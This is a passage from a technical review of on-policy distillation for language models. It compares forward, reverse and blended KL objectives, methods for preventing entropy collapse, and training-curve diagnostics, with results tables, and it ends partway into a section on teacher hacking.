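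The result was similar on science questions. According to Robert and Qader, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's Pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its Pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model also had higher token entropy than the GRPO model, despite finding fewer distinct solutions. A model can vary its wording while always taking the same approach, so high token entropy doesn't rule out a loss of distinct solutions.

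### Collapse with a frozen teacher

In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of extra information from the effect of a moving teacher by distilling a frozen Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B. They gave hints to the teacher, the student or both. When only one model had the hints, the student briefly did better than with ordinary distillation, then got worse as its entropy collapsed. When both had them, the late decline disappeared, but the student improved less than it did without hints.

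The collapse can therefore happen even when the teacher does not follow the student. Yu and colleagues call the underlying problem "privilege illusion". Part of the gap between the two models comes from information given to the teacher, and the student can imitate the confidence this information produces but not the knowledge itself. In a separate comparison, SDPO's entropy collapsed around step 95 and its accuracy then fell. The same method did not collapse with Zucchet and Linderman's default settings, but those settings may not be safe for every model and task.

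Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that even the direction of the entropy change can depend on the teacher. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, in "thinking" mode. The student always answered directly, and the frozen teacher used either mode. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on the NuminaMath dataset, with accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests:

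| Teacher's mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Student's entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 35.6 |
| Direct | Correct | Fell sharply | 59.5 |
| Direct | From another problem | Fell sharply | 67.6 |
| Thinking | Correct | Rose | 59.4 |
| Thinking | None | Rose | 60.3 |

With the direct teacher, entropy fell almost identically whether or not the solution belonged to the right problem. The content of the solution therefore can't explain the fall, which counts against the idea that the student becomes certain because its teacher has the answer.

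The loss may be responsible instead. OPSD limits how much each token can add to the forward KL,

$$\sum_v \min\!\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\; \tau\right),$$

and Shrestha and Tessier set the limit $\tau$ to 0.06 for the thinking teacher but $10^{-7}$ for the direct one. With so low a limit, almost every positive term is capped and has no gradient. The negative terms remain, and they belong to tokens that the student already rates higher than the teacher does. If the teacher gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the student gives them 70% and 30%, the capped loss is −0.09. If the student moves to 90% and 10%, the loss improves to −0.24, while the true forward KL worsens from 0.02 to 0.31. A loss like this would sharpen the student whatever solution the teacher had read. Training with the direct teacher and a limit of 0.06 would show whether the cap or the teacher's mode caused the collapse.

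The accuracy comparison also favors the low-entropy students. Shrestha and Tessier tested them with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, but didn't use one for the base model or the other students. They also selected the best checkpoint from each run, which for the direct teacher came at step 50 of 300. The table therefore gives little evidence of how these students performed after entropy had stayed low for a long time. Not every student improved, either. With the direct teacher and correct solutions, the 1.7-billion-parameter student finished slightly below its starting accuracy.

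### Comparing the remedies

Robert and Qader group the remedies by what they change: the weight that each token gets in the loss, the information that the teacher sees, and the way the teacher changes over time. For the last of these, they compare several rules:

| Teacher | When its weights change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never | Falls behind as the student improves |
| Live copy | At every step | Takes on the student's errors at once |
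| Slow average | Slightly at every step | Still absorbs some of the student's drift |
| Gated refresh | Only after the student's reward has improved | Needs a reliable measure of progress |

The argument for a gated refresh is that the teacher stays fixed between updates, so it cannot pick up the student's drift. A refresh at regular intervals lacks this protection because it may copy a student that is already getting worse. Robert and Qader found only one comparison of update rules that held the extra information constant, and the systematic study of refreshing used no extra information. They also warn that the collapses in that study appeared after several hundred steps, so a short test could make an unsafe rule look safe.

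Stopping gradients from flowing into the teacher is a less disputed safeguard. In SimSiam, an image method related to DINO, accuracy fell to 0.1% without it. OPSD and SDPO also stop these gradients, so their collapses need another explanation.

Robert and Qader propose, as a rule of thumb, that the teacher's extra information helps if the student could work it out when answering, and does harm if the student must simply assume it. A teacher that is given the final answer seldom uses words such as "wait" and "maybe", and training can remove these words from a student that still needs to check its work. In one study they cite, such training lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to a relative 17%. Another study replaced the full solution with a critique that rewrote only the student's incorrect steps, and accuracy rose by 5.27 points.

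However, direct comparisons conflict on which information is best. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, showing the final answer gave 59.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese general-knowledge test, compared with 63.0% with no extra information and 60.4% for the student before training. Hints that outlined the steps without carrying them out gave 71.3%. Shrestha and Tessier found almost the reverse on AIME 2024. With their direct teacher, the answer alone gave 66.7%, the full solution 61.1% and an abstract hint 31.1%. Yu and colleagues used a larger, separate teacher and a different loss, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend hints as a general cure for collapse.

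### When entropy rises too far

A frozen teacher and forward KL avoid the conditions under which Zucchet and Linderman saw collapse, but with this combination the student's entropy can rise too far instead. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy of students trained with OPSD rose above the teacher's and stayed there, which they call entropy overshoot. Some excess is expected, because forward KL leaves a student with more entropy than a teacher it cannot match, and a student without the solution can never fully match a teacher that has it.

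Overshoot did less damage than collapse. Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 44.5% before training and 44.6% after OPSD, so the student failed to improve but did not get worse. The other three models that Liu and colleagues tested also changed by half a percentage point or less.

Their remedy, E²-OPSD, compares the two models' entropies at each position,

$$\Delta_t = H(p_S) - H(p_T).$$

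If the student's entropy is lower than the teacher's, the loss is forward KL, which spreads out the student's probabilities. If it is higher, the loss is reverse KL, which concentrates them. Each update is also weighted by $\Delta_t^2/(\Delta_t^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\Delta_t$ is the entropy gap at position $t$ and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared gap in the batch. A gap of $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.5 and a gap of $3\sigma$ gets 0.9, while positions where the entropies nearly agree get almost none. With this method, the student's entropy stayed close to the teacher's throughout training.

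E²-OPSD also gives the teacher a similar solved problem instead of the solution to the current one. The teacher must then work out the answer itself, and its predictions on the student's text moved closer to the student's, with the forward KL falling from 0.155 to 0.115. For Qwen3-1.7B, this change alone raised accuracy from 44.6% to 46.0%. Switching and weighting the divergence without this change gave 48.4%, and the full method reached 48.9%, so most of the gain came from controlling the divergence. The benefit of a similar problem also fits Shrestha and Tessier's finding that a solution to the wrong problem can teach the student more than a solution to the right one.

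## Changing the divergence to prevent collapse

E²-OPSD switches between forward and reverse KL at each token. Other methods blend the two, add forward KL in selected places, or rewrite reverse KL. All of these methods are designed to preserve good alternatives while still using reverse KL's main strength, its quick suppression of text the teacher would not write. Reverse KL is weakest on tokens the student has almost stopped producing, so those tokens are a good place to start comparing the methods.

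### Blends of forward and reverse KL

Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), the 2023 method used as a baseline for AOPD, uses the same family of divergences as the AOPD sweep, in which $p_M = \beta p_T + (1-\beta)p_S$ is the mixture of the two models. In GKD's notation, $\beta = 0$ is the forward-KL end, $\beta = 1$ is the reverse-KL end, and $\beta = 0.5$ is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. GKD's $\lambda$ is the share of training text that the student writes, whereas Zucchet and Linderman use $\lambda$ for the divergence, with forward KL at $\lambda = 0$.

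For any member of the family, the gradient on the logit of token $j$ is

$$(1-\beta)\,p_S(j)\left[\log\frac{p_S(j)}{p_M(j)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_M)\right].$$

The factor $p_S(j)$, which makes reverse KL slow to restore a lost token, remains at every intermediate value of $\beta$. The mixture does remove the unlimited penalty on bad tokens. At $\beta = 0.5$ the log-ratio cannot exceed $\ln 2$, and *DRIFT* (2026) describes this bounded signal as a property of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

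DistiLLM, a 2024 method by Ko and colleagues, mixes a little of one model's distribution into the other's before comparing them. Its skewed forward KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, \alpha p_T + (1-\alpha)p_S)$, and its skewed reverse KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, (1-\alpha)p_T + \alpha p_S)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the skewed forward loss can never exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so a single token that the student has dropped can't dominate a batch, but the student also gets a weaker signal to recover that token.

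The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the second token's logit in the earlier example, where the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives the second only 0.1%. Each objective is rescaled to be as strong as plain KL when the student's and teacher's probabilities are nearly equal.

| Objective | Push on the neglected token |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.499 |
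| Jensen–Shannon family, β = 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Jensen–Shannon family, β = 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Skewed forward KL, α = 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Skewed reverse KL, α = 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Reverse KL | 0.007 |

A blend halfway between forward and reverse KL therefore treats a token to which the student gives almost no probability much as reverse KL does. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) accounts for this. Its method allows forward KL, reverse KL or any blend of the two for ordinary text, but it adds a term for the student's decision to stop writing, and this term always uses forward KL. The paper argues that once the student no longer stops, only forward KL keeps a gradient that pushes it back toward stopping.

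An ordinary weighted sum of the two KLs keeps the forward-KL push, but its weights are hard to interpret. In a toy example, Luong and colleagues found that early in training the reverse-KL gradient was often more than three times as large as the forward-KL gradient, and up to eight times. An equally weighted sum can therefore behave mostly like reverse KL at first.

### Forward KL on student-written text

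Forward KL requires the teacher to return a list of probabilities at each position, instead of the single number used in the usual sampled-token update. This doesn't require an extra pass, because the teacher already processes the whole rollout.

The cross-tokenizer study has some of the strongest results in favour of forward KL. Its student, Qwen3.5-2B, learned mathematics and coding from three teachers that divide text into tokens differently from the student, so the method first converts their probabilities to the student's vocabulary. These are the averages on three coding tests, with Pass@8 after the slash:

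| Teacher | Forward KL (β = 0) | Jensen–Shannon (β = 0.5) | Reverse KL (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 / 52.1 | 25.5 / 49.7 | 26.6 / 49.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 35.9 / 53.8 | 34.2 / 50.8 | 31.1 / 49.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 35.4 / 53.6 | 23.8 / 48.8 | 18.6 / 41.7 |

Forward KL was best in every row, both on single attempts and on eight. The reverse-KL run with MiniMax-M2.7 later collapsed, and the table gives its best result before the collapse. The order was less consistent in mathematics, where Jensen–Shannon led for the MiniMax teacher by 43.7% to 41.9%.

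Other coding experiments favour reverse KL. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, trained coding agents with a teacher that reads reminders about the task and about feedback the student had overlooked. Reverse KL beat forward KL on average SWE-bench scores in both comparisons, 46.0% to 45.2% and 47.9% to 46.7%. A small gap is expected because the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the two KLs are nearly equal when the models are close. The divergence also applies only to failed rollouts, while successful ones get ordinary supervised training.

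*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student. Training collapsed under forward KL, was moderately stable with rising entropy under Jensen–Shannon, and was most stable under reverse KL, which also gave the best AIME 2024 score. The proposed explanation is that forward KL makes the student cover all of the teacher's alternatives at prefixes the student wrote, which leads it into increasingly unfamiliar text.

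Piskorz and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When trained on their own rollouts, their forward-KL students produced largely incoherent, high-entropy text for a while, but still ended with more than 80% accuracy on Countdown. They may have recovered because the answers were short. Their teachers' answers averaged about 100 tokens, while a competition solution can take 10,000. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, about 10% of 100-token answers go wrong, but almost every 10,000-token answer does.

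One comparison that seems to favour forward KL may not have tested reverse KL at all. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a top-k forward KL gave higher entropy throughout and better scores at most checkpoints on science questions. The reverse-KL run used a common estimator called $k_3$, which for a sampled token is $r - 1 - \log r$ with $r = p_T/p_S$. The average value of this estimator is the reverse KL. But if software differentiates it directly, as that run did, the average gradient is

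$$\mathbb{E}_{p_S}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla \log p_S\big] = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\nabla \log p_S(v),$$

which is the gradient of forward KL. Unless the code corrects for this, the experiment compared a precise forward KL with a noisy one.

### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, March 2026) introduces EOPD, which uses forward KL only at positions where the teacher spreads its probability over several plausible next tokens. Everywhere else, it keeps the usual sampled-token update.

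Jin and colleagues started by comparing Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled from it in the standard way. When the models answered AIME problems, the teacher's entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with only 6.8% for the student. They measured each model's entropy on text it wrote itself, so the gap may partly reflect the student writing more predictable prose. They don't report a figure for the student before distillation, which would show how much of the gap training caused.

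They used a toy experiment to argue that reverse KL gives an unstable signal when the teacher is uncertain. The teacher is a fixed distribution over 80 tokens, five of which have raised logits, and a temperature setting makes it either peaked or diffuse. The student starts with random logits and samples only from its ten most probable tokens. After each sample $x$, it changes that token's logit by

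$$s_x \leftarrow s_x + \eta\,\big[\log p_T(x) - \log p_S(x)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_S$ covers only those ten tokens. With the peaked teacher, the student's favourite token changed 7.3 times on average over a run. With the diffuse one, it changed 84 times, and the list of ten tokens never settled.

Some of this instability comes from the setup. Suppose the student's ten tokens hold a share $Q$ of the teacher's probability and the student has learned their proportions perfectly. The bracket then equals $\log Q$ for every token the student samples. Because $\log Q$ is negative, the logits of those tokens keep falling until other tokens replace them. The effect almost disappears when $Q$ is close to 1, as it can be with a peaked teacher, but this teacher is diffuse, and even its five raised tokens hold only about a quarter of the probability. The experiment fairly illustrates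 a student that can't represent its teacher, but it includes no forward-KL run for comparison.

The full EOPD loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_t^{\text{OPD}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[H(p_T) > \tau\big]\sum_{v \in U}\tilde p_T(v)\,\log\frac{\tilde p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $U$ contains the teacher's 16 most probable tokens and $\tilde p_T$ is the teacher's probability rescaled over that list. The defaults are $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0.8$. Because the software doesn't rescale the student's probabilities, the added term pulls probability onto the list, so it works against support escape.

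Where the added term is active, it gives an abandoned token nearly the full forward-KL push. It is inactive in the two-token example above because an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold. EOPD therefore restores alternatives mainly where the teacher spreads its probability over three or more tokens. By the end of training, the term was active at 15% to 20% of positions. AOPD instead selects positions by the sign of the token advantage.

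Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into three base models and averaged the results on six mathematics tests:

| Student | Standard: accuracy (%) | Standard: Pass@8 (%) | EOPD: accuracy (%) | EOPD: Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.8 | 36.6 | 20.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2 | 48.3 | 31.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 61.8 |

Pass@8 improved more than accuracy for all three students, as expected if the method preserves alternative solutions. On AIME, the method's lead over standard distillation grew as the number of attempts rose to 128. The extra computation took little time, 2.16 seconds on a 47.8-second training step. It used an average of 219 megabytes of additional memory, compared with 1,618 for applying forward KL at every position.

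However, the accuracy gains are close to the variation between similar runs. When Jin and colleagues varied the threshold for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, MATH500 accuracy was 67.6% at $\tau = 1.0$, 64.8% at 1.2 and 67.6% at 1.4. A higher threshold only makes the method more like standard distillation, which scored 67.8%, so the dip at 1.2, about three times the method's average gain for that student, is probably noise.

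EOPD did not work well in self-distillation either. Liu and colleagues combined its rule with a teacher that had been given the solution, and average accuracy in four models differed from OPSD's by −0.3 to +0.6 points. EOPD uses only the teacher's entropy, so it can add forward KL even when the student is already too uncertain. E²-OPSD avoids this by switching to reverse KL, and that switch alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 44.6% to 47.6%.

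### A correction for the other tokens in reverse KL

In a paper that first appeared in April 2026, Luong and colleagues change reverse KL itself. In their decomposition, described earlier, the part for tokens other than the target $m$ is weighted by $1 - p_S(m)$, so it almost vanishes when the student is confident in $m$.

The four-token teacher assigns probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01), while the nearly collapsed student assigns 0.997 to the first token and 0.001 to each of the others. The student wrongly treats the last three tokens as equally good, and the divergence between the rescaled probabilities for those tokens is 0.70. Reverse KL multiplies this divergence by 0.003, the student's total probability on the three tokens, so the mistake adds only 0.002 to the loss. Reverse KL can therefore be low while the student has learned almost nothing about the alternatives.

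The correction, diversity-aware reverse KL (DRKL), replaces the changing weight with a constant $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRKL}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_S \,\|\, \tilde p_T) + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_S \,\|\, \hat p_T).$$

Here $\tilde p$ and $\hat p$ are defined as in the decomposition. The student can no longer shrink the second term by becoming more confident in the target.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the push on the second token in the example rises from 0.006 to 0.22, not far below forward KL's 0.30. However, most of the probability this token gains comes from the fourth token. The downward push on the overconfident first token is only 0.017, compared with 0.015 under reverse KL and 0.497 under forward KL. With DRKL, the student quickly learns which alternatives are better, but their total probability still recovers slowly. DRKL should therefore work better at preventing collapse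 than at reversing it.

Luong and colleagues tested the loss on instruction-following tasks, using both fixed responses and text the student wrote. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. These are averages over five test sets:

| Objective | Qwen3-4B, fixed text | OPT-1.3B, fixed text | Llama 3.2 1B, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 25.7 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
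| Jensen–Shannon | 25.8 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Skewed forward KL | 26.5 | 20.9 | 25.5 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 26.9 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| Reverse KL | 27.3 | 21.1 | 27.1 |
| DRKL | 27.7 | 23.1 | 27.6 |

DRKL scored highest in all three settings and took 0.58 seconds per step, compared with 0.57 for reverse KL. It beat reverse KL by more than half a point only with OPT. Forward KL's low scores may partly come from sampling at a temperature of 1, which hurts a high-entropy student's scores. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, a lower temperature removed most of a similar gap. Sampling can't explain DRKL's advantage over reverse KL in the same way, because the DRKL student had higher entropy than the reverse KL student where Luong and colleagues measured it.

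It is less clear which part of the change helps. Luong and colleagues multiplied the second term of ordinary reverse KL by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and all three versions did worse than DRKL. They conclude that the benefit comes from removing the shortcut, because making the term stronger was not enough. But their reverse-KL student had an average confidence of 0.91, so the term's usual weight is around 0.09. A constant weight of 0.5 is more than five times larger, while the control strengthened the term by at most 1.5 times. Holding $1 - p_S(m)$ constant during differentiation would remove the shortcut without changing the strength of the term.

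The fixed weight may also have a drawback. Even when the teacher assigns the target a probability of 99.9%, DRKL gives the order of the remaining tokens the same weight as at any other position, although that order hardly affects what the student writes. Accuracy declined slightly when $\gamma$ was above 2.

### What an entropy bonus can repair

The most direct way to raise entropy is to reward it. An entropy bonus subtracts $\lambda H(p_S)$ from the loss, where $\lambda$ now sets the size of the reward. With reverse KL, the best student then has

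$$p_S(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1/(1+\lambda)},$$

which is the teacher's distribution at a temperature of $1+\lambda$. In the four-token example with $\lambda = 1$, the student's probabilities become (0.39, 0.31, 0.24, 0.06). The bad fourth token rises from 1% to 6%, because the bonus takes no account of which alternatives are worth keeping.

The bonus is also weak on tokens that have nearly disappeared. Its push on the logit of token $j$ is

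$$\lambda\, p_S(j)\,\big[-\log p_S(j) - H(p_S)\big],$$

which has the same small factor as reverse KL. In the two-token example, a bonus with $\lambda = 1$ adds 0.007 to reverse KL's push of 0.007. Doubling so small a push is not much of a rescue.

An entropy bonus can counter some causes of collapse. It compensates for a faulty gradient that underweights the entropy term, and it can counteract the gradual loss of entropy in self-distillation if it starts early enough. It does not teach the student a missing end marker or correct a truncated loss that lets probability move to unscored tokens, in which case entropy may already be too high. In an established loop, the next token is nearly certain, so the bonus has almost no gradient. Changing the KL direction doesn't help there either, because the teacher's predictions match the student's, so masking or filtering the loops is still necessary.

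Jin and colleagues compared EOPD to a bonus and to advantage shaping, which adds a small entropy-dependent amount to each token's advantage. The table shows average results for these methods and other ways of using forward KL, with the 1.7-billion-parameter student tested on MATH500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME.

| Objective | Accuracy (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 30.4 | 47.9 |
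| Forward KL only | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Forward KL added everywhere | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Forward KL added at a random 20% of positions | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Advantage shaping | 29.8 | 50.9 |
| EOPD | 31.7 | 50.7 |

The entropy bonus and EOPD kept average entropy at about the same level, but EOPD's student was more accurate and was closer to the teacher in forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. This suggests that it matters where the entropy is, and that a student can have the right average entropy but have it at the wrong positions.

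The student trained with advantage shaping had much lower entropy during training, which Jin and colleagues give as the reason for its poor performance. But its Pass@8 is as good as EOPD's, so low token entropy did not stop it from finding different solutions. The differences are small, since one AIME problem changes this average by 0.8 points. Still, the table gives little reason to treat entropy as the goal. Entropy is useful for noticing that alternatives are disappearing, but Pass@k and distance from the teacher at uncertain positions are better measures of whether the student has kept good ones.

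### Coverage, accuracy and later training

A student can also have good coverage, meaning it solves many problems at least once in several attempts, without being the most accurate on a single attempt. On Countdown, Piskorz and colleagues found that when students trained on their own text, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on one attempt, but forward KL gave a significantly higher Pass@10. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5 models.

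Reverse KL did better on longer mathematics problems, where the teacher's solutions averaged 622 tokens. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL on student-written text had the highest MATH500 accuracy of the settings compared. This is weak evidence because each setting was run only once, but it fits the idea that extra uncertainty does more harm in a long answer.

Coverage matters more when reinforcement learning follows distillation, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds. A model that will answer each question only once can lose some alternatives with less harm. Piskorz and colleagues trained their Countdown students for another 300 steps with reinforcement learning on a harder version of the game. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly, then their rewards collapsed. Students that had learned from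 the teacher's text, either with forward KL or with reverse KL at the higher learning rate, started near zero and improved steadily to the highest final rewards, so the direction of KL alone did not determine the outcome.

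## Recognising the failure from training curves

No choice of divergence rules out collapse, so developers need to spot it during training. The student's measured divergence from the teacher is a poor guide. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained ten models with a frozen teacher that saw the solution, and compared the forward KL in the first and last ten steps. It rose by almost the same amount for Qwen3-1.7B (from 0.142 to 0.336) and Qwen3-4B (from 0.137 to 0.329), but the smaller model's accuracy rose by 1.3 points while the larger one's fell by 4.4. Both models trained on OPSD's capped loss, which can fall while the true KL rises.

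In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student also keeps changing the text on which the software computes the loss. A developer can separate this effect from real learning by saving some rollouts and scoring them again later. If $L_{\text{new}}(\text{old})$ is the new student's loss on the old text, then

$$L_{\text{new}}(\text{new}) - L_{\text{old}}(\text{old}) = \big[L_{\text{new}}(\text{old}) - L_{\text{old}}(\text{old})\big] + \big[L_{\text{new}}(\text{new}) - L_{\text{new}}(\text{old})\big].$$

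The first bracket is the change in loss from the student's new predictions on the same text, and the second is the change from the new text. Suppose the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but the new student still scores 0.18 on the old rollouts. Only 0.02 of the drop came from better predictions on the same text, and the other 0.13 came from the student writing different text.

This calculation needs a divergence over the full vocabulary or a list of tokens. A sampled-token estimate doesn't work on old rollouts, because the current student didn't choose those tokens. A large second bracket is a good reason to read some rollouts, but it doesn't prove collapse, since a student that reasons better may also write text on which the models agree.

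### What to measure

| Measurement | How to compute it | In a healthy run | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gap | Average of $H(p_S) - H(p_T)$ at the same prefixes | Moves towards zero or settles | Both models can be certain inside a loop |
| Share of positive advantages | Share of sampled tokens that the teacher rates above the student | Changes gradually | Ignores the size of the advantages |
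| Gradient norm | Overall size of the update, before any cap | Large at first, then falls | Also small when the student is stuck |
| Probability outside the scored tokens | One minus the student's total probability on the top-k list | Close to the teacher's | Near zero in a loop |
| Length, truncation and repetition | Average tokens, share cut off at the limit, share with highly compressible endings | Close to the teacher's | Compression misses loose padding |
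| Divergence on fixed teacher text | Forward KL at every position of saved teacher solutions | Falls | Leaves out prefixes with the student's own mistakes |
| Held-out accuracy and Pass@k | Several sampled answers to each of a fixed set of new problems | Both rise, or Pass@k holds steady | Noisy on small tests, and sensitive to the grader |

The next table shows how these measurements are likely to behave in four kinds of collapse. Few papers log all the measurements, so some entries are inferences from the formulas in earlier sections.

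| Measurement | Repetitive loops | Probability leaks off the list | Student cannot stop | Teacher follows the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Near zero for both models | Student's rises | Falls once loops begin | Both fall or both rise |
| Positive advantages | Share rises | Share falls | Very negative advantages at end markers | Advantages shrink towards zero |
| Gradient norm | Shrinks once loops are established | No clear pattern | Large contributions from end markers | Shrinks as the models agree |
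| Probability outside the scored tokens | Near zero | Rises steadily | Near zero | Near zero |
| Length, truncation, repetition | All rise | Can look normal | Length and truncation rise first | Varies |
| Divergence on teacher text | Stops falling or rises | Rises | Rises mainly at the ends of solutions | Rises against the original teacher |
| Accuracy and Pass@k | Fall, sometimes after a rise | Fall sharply | Can hold up if the answer comes first | Stall or fall |

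The gap between student and teacher entropy is least useful when the teacher also changes during training. In *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026), ordinary self-distillation lowered both models' entropy to about 0.1 nats per token in a Qwen3-4B run and raised both above 1 nat in an Olmo 3 7B run. The Qwen run then broke down quickly around step 80. Its reward fell to zero, its responses ran to the 32,000-token limit, and both entropies spiked. Developers should therefore plot each model's entropy as well as the gap.

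Measured entropy also depends on the text used to measure it. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) compares three methods over 272 rollout steps, measuring each student's entropy on its own responses. One method produced longer responses and lower entropy, and the difference lasted through the run. Some of the entropy difference may come from more predictable writing. Measuring entropy on saved teacher solutions removes this effect.

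No single share of positive advantages is healthy for every run. Li, Xue and colleagues scored text from a Qwen3-1.7B student before any training. The student answered directly, and the teacher was the same model in thinking mode. Only 14.0% of tokens had a positive advantage, and 70.9% had a negative one. The researchers found that the starting share did not predict final accuracy, so a sudden change within a run is more informative than the level. In the collapsed AOPD run, for example, the share of tokens with non-positive advantages fell sharply.

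Li, Xue and colleagues recommend treating a joint rise in entropy and gradient norm as a warning of collapse. They saw both rise in a 4-billion-parameter student that had already gone through supervised training and GRPO. Its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 3.5%, and its average response grew from 14,200 tokens to 37,600. They found that no single curve reliably predicted final accuracy.

### Token overlap in successful and failed runs

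Li, Zuo and colleagues, who first reported the failing Qwen3 pair that Cui and colleagues studied, also track how many of the two models' most probable tokens are the same. If the student's top 16 and the teacher's top 16 have 12 tokens in common at a prefix, the overlap is 75%. Within the set of shared tokens $O$, they rescale both models' probabilities to sum to one and compute

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{v \in O} \bar p_S(v)\big[\log \bar p_T(v) - \log \bar p_S(v)\big] = -\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_S \,\|\, \bar p_T)}{|O|}.$$

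They call this the overlap-token advantage. It is negative when the models disagree and zero when they match. The entropy gap is an absolute value, so it shows how large a mismatch is but not whether the student is too certain or too uncertain.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was the student and was distilled from two teachers. Distilling from JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between student and teacher. Distilling from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B brought no improvement, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL.

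| | JustRL-1.5B as teacher | R1-Distill-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | Rose from about 72% to 91% | Stagnated |
| Entropy gap | Narrowed | Stagnated |
| Overlap-token advantage | Approached zero | Stagnated |
| Training loss | Started high and fell | Started much lower and changed little |
| Gradient norm | Large for much of the run | Small throughout |

A developer who chose between the two runs by starting loss would have picked the wrong one. The shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of each model's probability, and training on them alone worked almost as well as training on the student's full list.

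It is less clear why the 7B teacher failed. Its average advantage separated correct from incorrect rollouts about as well as JustRL's did. A randomly chosen correct rollout scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time with the 7B teacher and 73% of the time with JustRL. A check like informativeness would therefore probably not have predicted the failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the 7B teacher's corrections at different positions partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

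Overlap measures can also mislead. The overlap-token advantage is divided by the number of shared tokens, so a rise in overlap from 72% to 91% would bring it about a fifth closer to zero even if the divergence stayed the same. It also leaves out any token that is probable under the teacher but missing from the student's list. In another experiment, a student without a warm-up performed worse than a warmed-up one, even though its overlap-token advantage was sometimes as good. Li, Zuo and colleagues therefore also track the total probability that each model gives to the shared tokens.

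### Trouble that starts late in the text

Li, Zuo and colleagues repeated the successful pairing with six response-length limits, from 500 to 15,000 tokens. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. With 10,000 and 15,000, the overlap dropped sharply late in training, while the student's entropy and the gradient norm spiked.

In the 15,000-token run, high entropy first appeared near the end of responses, then spread to earlier positions as training continued. Plotting entropy by position would show this rise sooner than averaging it over whole responses. If entropy rises from 0.3 to 1.0 in only the last tenth of every response, the average rises only from 0.30 to 0.37.

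The teacher's guidance also gets weaker late in a long response. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various lengths, and had the teacher finish them. After the first 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Some of this decline is expected because a response that long may already have settled on an answer.

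Li, Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in self-distillation. Even before training, teacher and student predictions became more alike later in the response. When only 256 tokens per rollout were scored, accuracy was highest after training on the first 256 and lowest after training on the last 256. Low divergence late in a response may therefore mean only that the teacher has little left to correct.

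### When the student copies the teacher's errors

In most of the failures so far, the student doesn't learn to behave like its teacher. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* examines the opposite problem, where the student gets closer to an imperfect teacher and further from the truth. The paper uses a third model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as an oracle to represent the truth.

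Tiapkin and colleagues first trained a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million on a limited number of the oracle's responses, 25,000 in the main summarisation task. The student then learned only from the teacher, on 200,000 prompts, for 50 passes through the data. They measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out prompts.

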